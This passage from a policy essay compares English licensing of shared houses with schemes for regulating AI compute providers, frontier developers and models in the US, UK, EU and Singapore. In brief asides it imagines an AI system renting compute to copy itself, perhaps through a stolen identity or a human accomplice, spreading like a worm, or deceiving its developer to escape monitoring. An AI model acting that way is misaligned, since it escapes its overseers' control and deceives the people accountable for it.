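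The other two roles involve judging the customer. As verifiers, compute providers would check who the customer is and whether its declarations are accurate, for example whether a training run was large enough to require a report to the government. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues extend this to switching off an AI system that has started copying itself from machine to machine like a computer worm.

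Airlines already do all four jobs, because aviation law makes them maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks have similar duties under the rules against money laundering, and in some countries cloud companies must detect and report child sexual abuse material. These precedents show that it would not be strange to make a private firm police its customers. They are weaker evidence that the policing would work, because an airline can learn most of what it needs from a passport, while a compute provider has to infer what a customer is doing from patterns of hardware use.

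Heim and colleagues concede much of this. They say customers might disguise a training run as something else, and they list this as an unsolved problem. They also hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a customer prove that it ran a safety test without revealing its model. This technique uses protected hardware to run code that even the machine's owner cannot read. It needs more research, but a regulator could already demand security and record-keeping, which need much less.

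The proposal would affect few customers. It covers workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would not apply to a university group renting a few dozen chips. It also excludes services that only let people use a finished model, because those users do not control the hardware.

Under an HMO licence, a landlord takes on something close to the first role and very little of the other three. The landlord maintains the alarm and the staircase, and the council checks them. Under Heim and colleagues' plan, the operator would do part of the regulator's work, so the regulator would have to trust the operator more than a council trusts a landlord.

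### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim had worked out the verifying role the year before, borrowing it from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify a client's identity before opening an account. At the time, no American cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested a scheme similar to theirs.

Egan and Heim's immediate concern was a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill in Congress proposed to ban this. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected that it would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and that the United States would lose both market share and oversight.

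Once an exporter ships a chip, nobody can recall it or control what the buyer does with it. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider can see how much computing the customer is using and end access at any moment. This continuous control is hard to get any other way. Unlike a council that discovers a dangerous HMO, a provider that suspends a training run doesn't have to think about rehousing anyone.

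The scheme would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which is easy to convert into operations. If a customer rented the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example for 100 days, the bill would show 24 million chip-hours, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's code, although it has to estimate what fraction of their top speed the chips achieve in practice.

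For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect identity information, look for signs of fraud, keep records and compare each customer with profiles the government considers high-risk. It would report any match to the Department of Commerce, and the government could order it to deny access. Officials would periodically revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its work between two providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. Competitors who exchange information about their customers risk breaking competition law, so Egan and Heim also ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

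They mention a further use for identity checks, though only in a footnote. An AI system might one day try to rent computing power for its own use, such as running more copies of itself. If every large customer has to be a real legal entity, the system should fail the check. It might pass with a stolen identity or a human accomplice, but it would at least have to deceive someone.

Customer checks work best when the developer and the owner of the chips are different companies. A company that trains models in its own data centre would be checking its own identity. Egan and Heim suggest that such firms should monitor and record their internal use in the same way. Those records would be useful, but they would come from the developer, so the regulator would again be relying on self-reporting unless it could inspect the site. A licence with inspection therefore adds more for these clusters than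 a customer check does.

### Permission for the run and permission for the site

Egan and Heim call the provider "a natural checkpoint" for later rules that might apply above a certain amount of computation. In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, describes what such rules might be. The next steps he proposes for national regulation include risk assessments and pre-approvals, usage reports from data centres, and another check before a company releases a model.

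Under a pre-approval system, a developer would need consent before starting a very large training run. Officials could compare the developer's account with the data centre's usage reports. If a report showed a large run that nobody had applied for, they would have grounds for a visit.

Pre-approval does require permission, but it covers an activity, so each new training run would need its own approval. An English council licenses a house for up to five years and does not approve each tenancy. If the danger lies in particular training runs, approving each one would work better than licensing the cluster, and the usage reports would then mainly help catch people who break the rules.

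Belfield also addresses the risk that developers might move abroad, a problem that Heim and colleagues consider critical to the success of their own scheme. He proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules, and an agreement to stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The plan depends on chip-making remaining concentrated in a few friendly countries.

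*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, proposes a direct counterpart to the HMO licence. Operators of data centres and cloud services above a set computing capacity would need a compute licence. This licence is not meant to be sufficient by itself, and the plan adds separate licences for training models and for applications.

Draft treaties go further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries that joined would have to locate and register AI clusters and bring them into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. The threshold would be the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about two servers.

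At that size, regulators lose the advantage of having few, conspicuous sites, because two servers fit in a cupboard and need no special grid connection. The draft defends its very intrusive system on the ground that the alternative may be human extinction, and it relies on tracking chips from the factory onwards. A scheme meant only to oversee the largest developers does not need to go so far and can cover only sites that are easy to find.

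### The American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States came close to requiring reports on clusters, though it never proposed to license them. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that developed the most powerful models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster above a set size would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

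The order also adopted customer checks, directing cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues, who describe these checks, wanted the government to extend them to domestic customers, since an American company could also build something dangerous.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required the reports on models and clusters every quarter. It had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the instruction the proposal was based on.

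This was a form of registration, so the department would have had no licence to refuse or withdraw. But it would have given the government a list of large clusters, which any later licensing scheme would need.

Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so he did not have to wait for Congress. Scottish ministers also used an existing Act to license HMOs, but they put their order to a vote in Parliament, and it became law. The American scheme depended on a president's instruction, so the next president could end it by signing an order.

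### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has chosen to regulate data centres as essential services. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the same category as power stations and water supplies. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add legal duties to that status.

The Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend existing cybersecurity regulations to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company uses the data centre only for its own purposes. Operators would have to take proportionate measures against risks to their systems and give the regulator information about themselves. After a serious incident, they would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and tell affected customers. Ofcom, the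 communications regulator, would supervise them, and fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Bill does not create a licence, because an operator above the threshold takes on the duties automatically and does not have to satisfy Ofcom before switching on the machines. In housing terms, it combines registration with a general duty of care. Its 10 MW rule for private use means it would still cover a large cluster that an AI company builds for itself.

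The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July, followed by committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October. Ministers plan to fill in its details through further regulations and a consultation with industry.

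The shortage of grid connections gives the British government more leverage over developers, but it uses faster connections as a reward. Clark describes a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, which offers quicker connections to "strategic" data centres that meet tests on matters such as environmental standards and investment in skills. A developer who ignores the covenant can still build, after a longer wait. The government could add AI safeguards to the tests without passing a licensing law, but they would not bind a company willing to wait.

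### Singapore's two licences

Singapore's law is a true licensing law, because the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) makes it an offence to operate a data centre above a certain size without permission from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's technology regulator. Parliament passed the Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of every MP who spoke. In a speech summarised in CNA's *Tan Kiat How on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), the minister Tan Kiat How said the Bill should give IMDA the tools to be "an effective gatekeeper".

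Outages led to Singapore's digital infrastructure law. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists three. In February 2023 a power surge shut down the cooling at a data centre and interrupted cloud services for several hours. In October 2023 another cooling failure disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. In September 2024 a fire at a data centre disrupted online shops and other platforms.

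Singapore's government first raised the idea of a law in March 2024, according to Singapore Law Watch, and passed one about two and a half years later. In England, the Housing Act 2004 came twenty-four years after the Kilburn fire. Nobody appears to have died in the Singapore outages, but they disrupted banks, government bodies and large numbers of customers on the same day. On this evidence, a failure that causes disruption across an economy can lead to licensing sooner than a long series of small fatal fires.

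The law creates two licences:

| | Foundational digital infrastructure licence | Data centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Data centres of at least 10 MW that serve other companies; cloud firms with average revenue of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | Operators of data centres of at least 3 MW, including those for the operator's own use |
| Purpose | Security and resilience | Energy and water efficiency |
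| Main duties | Protect the service from intruders and cyberattacks, limit interruptions, plan for recovery, report incidents | Meet efficiency standards for the building and, later, the equipment; report regularly on compliance |

The megawatts refer to the power a data centre can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling. If an AI chip and its share of the server draw about 1.5 kilowatts, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 15 MW and exceeds both limits. A large data centre that rents space to other companies needs both licences. Lee reports that about two-thirds of the country's data centres cross the thresholds for the resilience licence.

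#### How the licences compare with an HMO licence

The applicant for a data centre licence must show that it has relevant experience and can carry out its duties, which is a corporate version of the fit and proper person test for English landlords. Where several companies have a say in running the site, the law treats the one with the greatest authority over its policies as the operator. This determines which company in a chain of owners and tenants has to apply, and it resembles the English presumption that the licence should go to whoever controls the house.

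Each data centre licence also states the maximum electrical load at which the site may run, just as an HMO licence states the maximum number of people who may live in the house. IMDA can reduce the permitted load as a penalty, which shrinks an operation without closing it. This is the law's most relevant provision for anyone who wants to limit how much computing happens in one place, although its purpose is to save electricity.

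In other respects the Singapore licences are more flexible than the English ones. IMDA decides how long each licence lasts and can approve its transfer to a new owner. It can refuse a licence on grounds of national security or the public interest, whereas an English council must apply a fixed list of tests. It can also hold competitions for a limited amount of new capacity and make the winners' promises about investment or green energy binding conditions. The cloud licence applies to companies that serve Singapore from abroad as well.

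An operator that breaches its duties or licence conditions faces a penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. IMDA can also revoke the licence or suspend it for up to a year. The fine for operating without a licence is much smaller, at up to S$100,000, plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A company with an annual turnover of S$500 million in Singapore could therefore pay S$50 million for breaching a condition, but less than S$4 million for operating unlicensed for a year after conviction. The law seems to have been written on the assumption that operators will not try to hide large data centres, which is reasonable for about 70 buildings but would not be for bedsits.

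IMDA has yet to set the efficiency standards, and the detailed security requirements will come later in regulations and codes of practice. Some MPs worried during the debate that the rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries. The ministry has promised existing data centres enough time to adapt.

#### What the licences leave out

The law covers resilience, security and efficiency. It does not cover what an AI model can do, who trains it or whether anyone has tested it. Some of the security duties would help protect model weights from theft, but their purpose is to keep services running and customers' data safe.

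The resilience licence also does not apply to a data centre that a company uses solely for its own internal purposes, which is where an AI regulator would most want coverage. A developer that built a 100 MW cluster in Singapore and used it only to train its own models would need only the efficiency licence. The British Bill has no licence, but it would impose security duties on a private cluster of that size.

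IMDA may attach any conditions to either licence and can change them after hearing objections. A future regulator might try to use this power to require customer checks or records of large training runs. An operator could object that Parliament passed the law to prevent outages and save energy, and its appeal would go to the minister, whose decision is final. As the law stands, a data centre could hold both licences and meet every standard in them while being used to train a model that teaches people to hack into other people's computers.

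## The case for regulating the model or its developer

People who want to regulate the model or its developer argue that the operator of a building makes almost none of the decisions that make a model dangerous. Suppose two companies rent identical clusters for 100 days. One removes research on dangerous viruses from its training data, spends months testing the finished model and lets customers use it only through its own website. The other keeps the virus research, skips the tests and posts the model weights online for anyone to download. Both clusters have the same chips and locks and use about the same amount of electricity, so an inspector who visited them would see no difference. But the second company may have given anyone with enough chips a model that can help them make biological weapons, and it cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

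Frontier companies, those doing the most advanced AI work, are also easier to count than clusters. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten, far fewer than the data centres in Singapore alone. A duty on a company also still applies when the company moves its work to another cluster.

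Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to select which companies to regulate. They spend much of their argument explaining why they would not select models by size. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

### The trouble with counting operations

Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about three times the 100-day run described earlier. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the rule would eventually cover ordinary companies. Legislators then limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

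In the same month OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Such a model does better the more computation it uses on each question, so some of its ability comes from inference, which a count of training operations leaves out. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many leading models of the day at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, though they rely on size estimates that Microsoft researchers published, possibly by accident.

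Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and legislators would have to decide whether that work counts. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so some operations happen twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its computation might count as training. A developer might also use a large regulated model to find a more efficient design, then build an equally capable model below the threshold. Legislators could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have an incentive to arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

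Good drafting can meet part of this objection. New York's later law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, towards a model's total computation, but it leaves out the computation the model uses to answer questions.

A legislature could instead regulate dangerous traits directly, for example by covering any model with a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise against this for now, because researchers disagree about how to measure such tendencies. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to test for the tendency, since a company that found it would become subject to the law.

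### Selecting companies by what they spend

Their alternative is a rule for any company that spends above a set amount on advanced AI. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and a legislator can follow it without understanding how the models work.

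Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers, because much of the risk comes from how the company conducts itself. Drug regulators approve each product, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law largely regulates the bank itself. A foreign state might steal a valuable algorithm from an AI developer, a saboteur might get a job there, or its managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. A rule about models would miss all of these. It would also be hard to apply to a system in which dozens of small models, each below the threshold, work together.

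A company-level rule also removes the need to define when a model counts as new, which is hard because developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

A developer might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in company, labour and banking law, and it would be easy to spot among so few firms. The problem would be harder if dangerous capabilities spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still regulate the largest developers, but they admit that for the rest "we do not have any very good answer". Their trigger therefore works best while the danger is concentrated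 in the companies that spend the most.

The spending trigger also leaves open how strict the duties should be. The proposal lists options without endorsing any. They range from publishing information to supervision like that of nuclear power, which includes continuous inspection and operating licences for each site. A country could therefore select companies by their spending and still license the clusters those companies use.

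### A licence without an address

ControlAI, which proposed the compute licence in *A Narrow Path*, also wants developers to be licensed. Its British policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes making the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, a regulator with legal powers. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. To get one, it would have to present plans for reducing the risks, including a plan for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.

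Another company that wanted to build a product on the licensed model would need an application licence. The regulator would grant it automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable. A board within the regulator could order a model or product to be shut down.

The training licence resembles an HMO licence in its most important feature, because the developer must satisfy an authority before going ahead. It is not tied to a building, which shows that a government can require licences for AI without licensing sites. The brief also includes the compute licence for sites, with a threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

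These two thresholds are far apart. A cluster of 100 of the chips in the earlier example would reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s but would take more than three years at full speed to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore apply to many sites too small to train a licensable model by themselves. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from spreading one run across several small sites, but it gives the regulator many more sites to supervise.

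The brief also proposes outright bans, which would apply to models of any size. One would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan say frontier developers are already trying hard to automate much of their research, so this ban would stop work central to the companies' plans. The companies would probably fight it harder than the licences.

### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

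Legislatures have so far required developers to publish and report information. None of these four laws requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model.

| Law | Who is covered | What they publish or report | Who checks | Prior permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model; critical incidents, normally within 15 days | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue | No |
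| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator reviews reports; attorney general can sue | No, but large developers must file a statement and pay a share of costs |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar documents; incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general can sue | No |
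| EU, AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; fuller duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation; summary of training content; serious incidents for the riskiest models | European Commission's AI Office, which can test models | No, but providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold |

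California's law, SB 53, came first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, SB 53 also protects employees who report safety violations and sets up a group to design a public cloud platform, CalCompute. This plan to provide more computing capacity is the law's main provision on hardware.

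The states combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Their laws cover a developer once it starts training a very large model, and add duties if its revenue is high enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step. But revenue is a weaker test than spending. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent it on research before selling anything would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test, but would escape the fuller duties in all three states.

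#### What New York requires

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

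The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could be this dangerous, what it does in that case, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from that internal use. When it releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments, but it may do this on the day of release, and nobody in government has to read them before then.

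New York's RAISE Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. In housing terms, this is registration rather than licensing, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and three people the state can contact, and the Act sets no safety test for accepting it. The developer must renew the statement every two years. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration.

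The companies also share the whole cost of running the scheme, which English councils cannot put into an application fee since the Richmond judgment.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, so New York has in practice put AI developers under the kind of regulator that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

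#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois copied much of this and added an annual audit. Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirements to publish a framework and undergo the audit both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while disclosure to the state and whistleblower duties start a year earlier. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* adds that the law gives auditors rights of access and requires publication of audit results.

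Incident reports in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadline as 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the largest developers offer their models nationwide.

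#### The EU's powers over models

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers more companies and gives the authorities more power. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities, which would allow it to include a model like o1-mini.

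Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, so a law about models also covers the security of the cluster. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and, if necessary, requiring the provider to restrict or withdraw it. English councils have similar powers over hazards in any home.

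### Britain's supplier clause and the White House accord

The British government is trying to regulate AI developers through their customers. In October 2026, it proposed a new clause on AI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Elle Smith's opinion article in UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

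Smith probably reads the clause broadly, since she worries about the lack of scrutiny and about delays to the release of new models in Britain. Telecompaper describes a narrower purpose, to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Much will depend on the later regulations. The Bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered changes from the Lords on 24 November and that the Lords will consider the Bill again on 7 December.

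The clause reverses the plan for cloud companies to check their customers. A developer would come under British supervision because of who uses its model, regardless of where it trained the model or who owned the chips. Like the state laws, the clause would not require developers to get permission in advance.

The United States government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before the standards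 are ready. The deadline is a full year before Illinois's audits begin, but missing it is not an offence.

### Relying on the developer's account

These arrangements depend heavily on what developers find out about their own models and choose to write down. In New York, the developer writes the framework, sets the level at which a model counts as dangerous and carries out the assessment. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, including failing to follow the framework. Such a failure is easier to detect when the developer's promises are detailed than when they are vague. The developer can redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

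Incident reports have a similar weakness. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it concludes that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If a model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, that is a reportable incident, but the developer can report it only if it discovers the deception. The developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, even if a foreign government has stolen its most capable model.

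Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public depends on large developers to know what advanced models can do. They call this reliance possibly "disturbing", but expect it to last even under robust regulation. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it never ran. The audits are less likely to show that the tests were good enough, because the law requires an audit of compliance and the audited company hires the auditor.

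Government testing offers a more independent check. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon when he spoke. But he also described weeks of talks with the developers and the American government to keep the institute's access to models before release. By contrast, a housing officer with a warrant can enter a shared house without the landlord's agreement.

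Officials also lack a simple way to check what developers tell them. Firefighters at Kilburn could detect overcrowding by counting the beds, but a model's capabilities can't be counted, and a test that fails to find one may just be a poor test. Narayan said the government would explore whether British expertise in hardware could help verify developers' claims. Using hardware this way would bring chips back into a system built around regulating the company.

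Until then, the best information not prepared by the developer may come from employees and users. Their reports help only if officials act on them, as the council failed to do before the Clanricarde Gardens fire. New York will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. Under the Act, its office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from anyone else.

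## The case against mandatory licences

Some people oppose licensing either the cluster or the company that uses it. Their reasons resemble those British ministers gave for leaving shared houses unlicensed: licensing costs money to run, drives suppliers away, and burdens people who obey the law more than those who ignore it. Critics of AI licensing add that the largest companies might welcome it because it would keep out competitors. This was less of a worry with landlords, because their representatives opposed licensing.

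### Cheap rooms and costly precautions

In 1980, after the Kilburn fire, the home secretary William Whitelaw said that the risk in hostels was not serious enough to justify the burden of regulating them. But Ewen reports that, by the Home Office's own figures, a fire was three or four times as likely in an HMO as in a house with one household, and serious injury or death nine or ten times as likely.

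Later ministers objected mostly to the cost. George Young argued in 1984 that a national licence would increase councils' spending when the government was trying to hold it down. The campaigners' scheme would have paid for itself, but only by moving money from the social security budget to council housing departments, so the dispute was partly about which budget would bear the cost.

Young's objection that licensing would discourage landlords from letting rooms is harder to answer. The government warned in its 1994 consultation paper that landlords would either raise rents to pay for improvements or leave the market. Suppose the five-bedroom terraced house brings in £100 a week for each room, and one room is too small for an adult under today's rules. To keep the same income, the landlord would have to charge the other four tenants £125 each. If they could not pay that, the landlord might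 sell the house to a family, and all the tenants would have to find somewhere else to live.

Paul Knapman, the coroner in the Clanricarde Gardens case, also investigated the deaths of homeless people who froze in winter. According to McIntosh, he asked whether it was sensible to improve homes if doing so raised rents and put more people on the streets. He called this conflict an "insoluble problem". McIntosh thinks the Clanricarde houses were a death-trap, but says that people who make this argument today have a point.

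The conflict is real for building work but slight for basic equipment. The wired alarm system that could have saved two lives in Glasgow cost about £100, which is £4 a year per tenant if five tenants share the cost over five years. Enclosing a staircase costs far more, but the government could have paid for some of that work. Ewen reports that only 1% of home improvement grants went towards fire escapes. Public bodies were also paying much of the rent in the worst houses, as at Gloucester Place, and could have refused to pay for rooms without a safe way out.

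Ministers preferred general duties to licences. In 1994 Michael Howard, then home secretary, defended a plan to make those who create a fire risk responsible for assessing and dealing with it. He was speaking six months after a fire at a Scarborough hostel whose owner had ignored an order to improve the escape route. The Fire Brigades Union replied that repealing fire precautions law would look like lowering standards, and asked for houses in multiple occupation to be inspected and certified instead.

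After Parliament passed the Housing Act 2004, an article in *The Times* on behalf of the National Landlords Association warned that the better landlords would decide that letting was "just not worth the hassle". Landlords who apply for a licence pay the fee and do the paperwork, while those who never apply avoid both unless the council finds out. The objection is strong wherever councils do not look for unlicensed houses.

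### The attempt to exempt asylum accommodation

The supply argument came up again in March 2023, when the government needed rooms for asylum seekers. Ministers published draft regulations that would have let landlords house them for the Home Office for two years without an HMO licence. Garvie quotes the ministers' argument that local licensing standards, such as minimum room sizes, limited how many people each house could hold and so raised the cost to taxpayers. The Home Office also thought that asylum seekers should not get more space than the national standard.

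The complaint was about councils whose standards exceeded the national minimum. Ministers could have addressed it by capping those standards for asylum housing, but the draft regulations would have removed the whole licence, including its fire safety conditions.

The exemption might also have moved rooms from one group of poor tenants to another. Garvie expected that if the Home Office paid more for a fuller house, landlords would stop letting to benefit claimants or to councils housing homeless families. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, predicted that landlords would switch their properties to the exempt system, as Local Government Lawyer reported.

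The draft regulations got through a Commons committee and the Lords in May 2023 but still needed final approval from MPs. More than 130 organisations asked ministers to drop them. In July eight asylum seekers living in hotels, one of them a five-year-old, challenged them in the High Court. Doughty Street Chambers' *Government concedes judicial review of regulations removing licensing requirements*, an account by the claimants' barristers, says documents released for the case showed that Michael Gove, the housing secretary, whose own department had put the regulations forward, had opposed them early on.

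The afternoon before the hearing, the government told the court that it would no longer defend the case. Its lawyers confirmed on 7 February 2024 that it had withdrawn the regulations and did not intend to bring new ones. The judge ordered it to pay the claimants' costs. Because the case ended without a hearing, no court decided whether the exemption would have been lawful.

Councils can still enforce the rules on asylum accommodation. Garden Court Chambers' *Judicial Review dismissed* (2025) describes a case in which the High Court allowed Swindon's council to continue prosecuting the company Clearsprings Ready Homes over standards in this housing. A government that becomes a large customer of AI clusters could similarly be tempted to exempt its own suppliers.

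### Whether anyone could enforce an AI licence

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that a malicious developer would train a model without a licence. The state would then have to monitor data centres for large training runs, which would get harder as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition model to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of 2023, needed 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the lowest rental price Kapoor and Narayanan give, $1.44 per chip-hour, that would cost about $800,000. They concluded that licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

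*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cuts an earlier estimate of the leading AI models' head start to a few months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, now follow the leading models that closely, and rival states can catch up about as fast. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, and says that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

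Supporters of compute governance think chips are the bottleneck. The two sides are partly talking about different stages, since training a leading model takes a very large cluster but running a copy takes far fewer chips. A cluster licence could therefore influence who gets a new capability first, but it could not stop the capability from spreading once somebody released the model's weights. The licence could still serve that limited aim as costs fall, because the companies at the frontier keep using bigger clusters.

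The value of a few months depends on how people use them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient.

They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Governments could pay people who report software flaws, help hospitals and schools test their systems, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would work even against a model trained in secret. But they admit that the American government has done little of this so far. A country could also do both, taking all these measures and licensing clusters.

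Kapoor and Narayanan judge how "extraordinary" an intervention is by whether it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. HMO licensing does none of these, because tenants had been dying for years, the landlord controlled the staircase, and Parliament passed the Act. Singapore's data centre licences also look fairly ordinary by these criteria, since the outages had already happened and the operators ran the cooling systems that failed. The housing precedent gives much less support to a licence meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, which would restrict cluster operators before the harm occurred, and often because of what their customers might do.

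#### Writing the test

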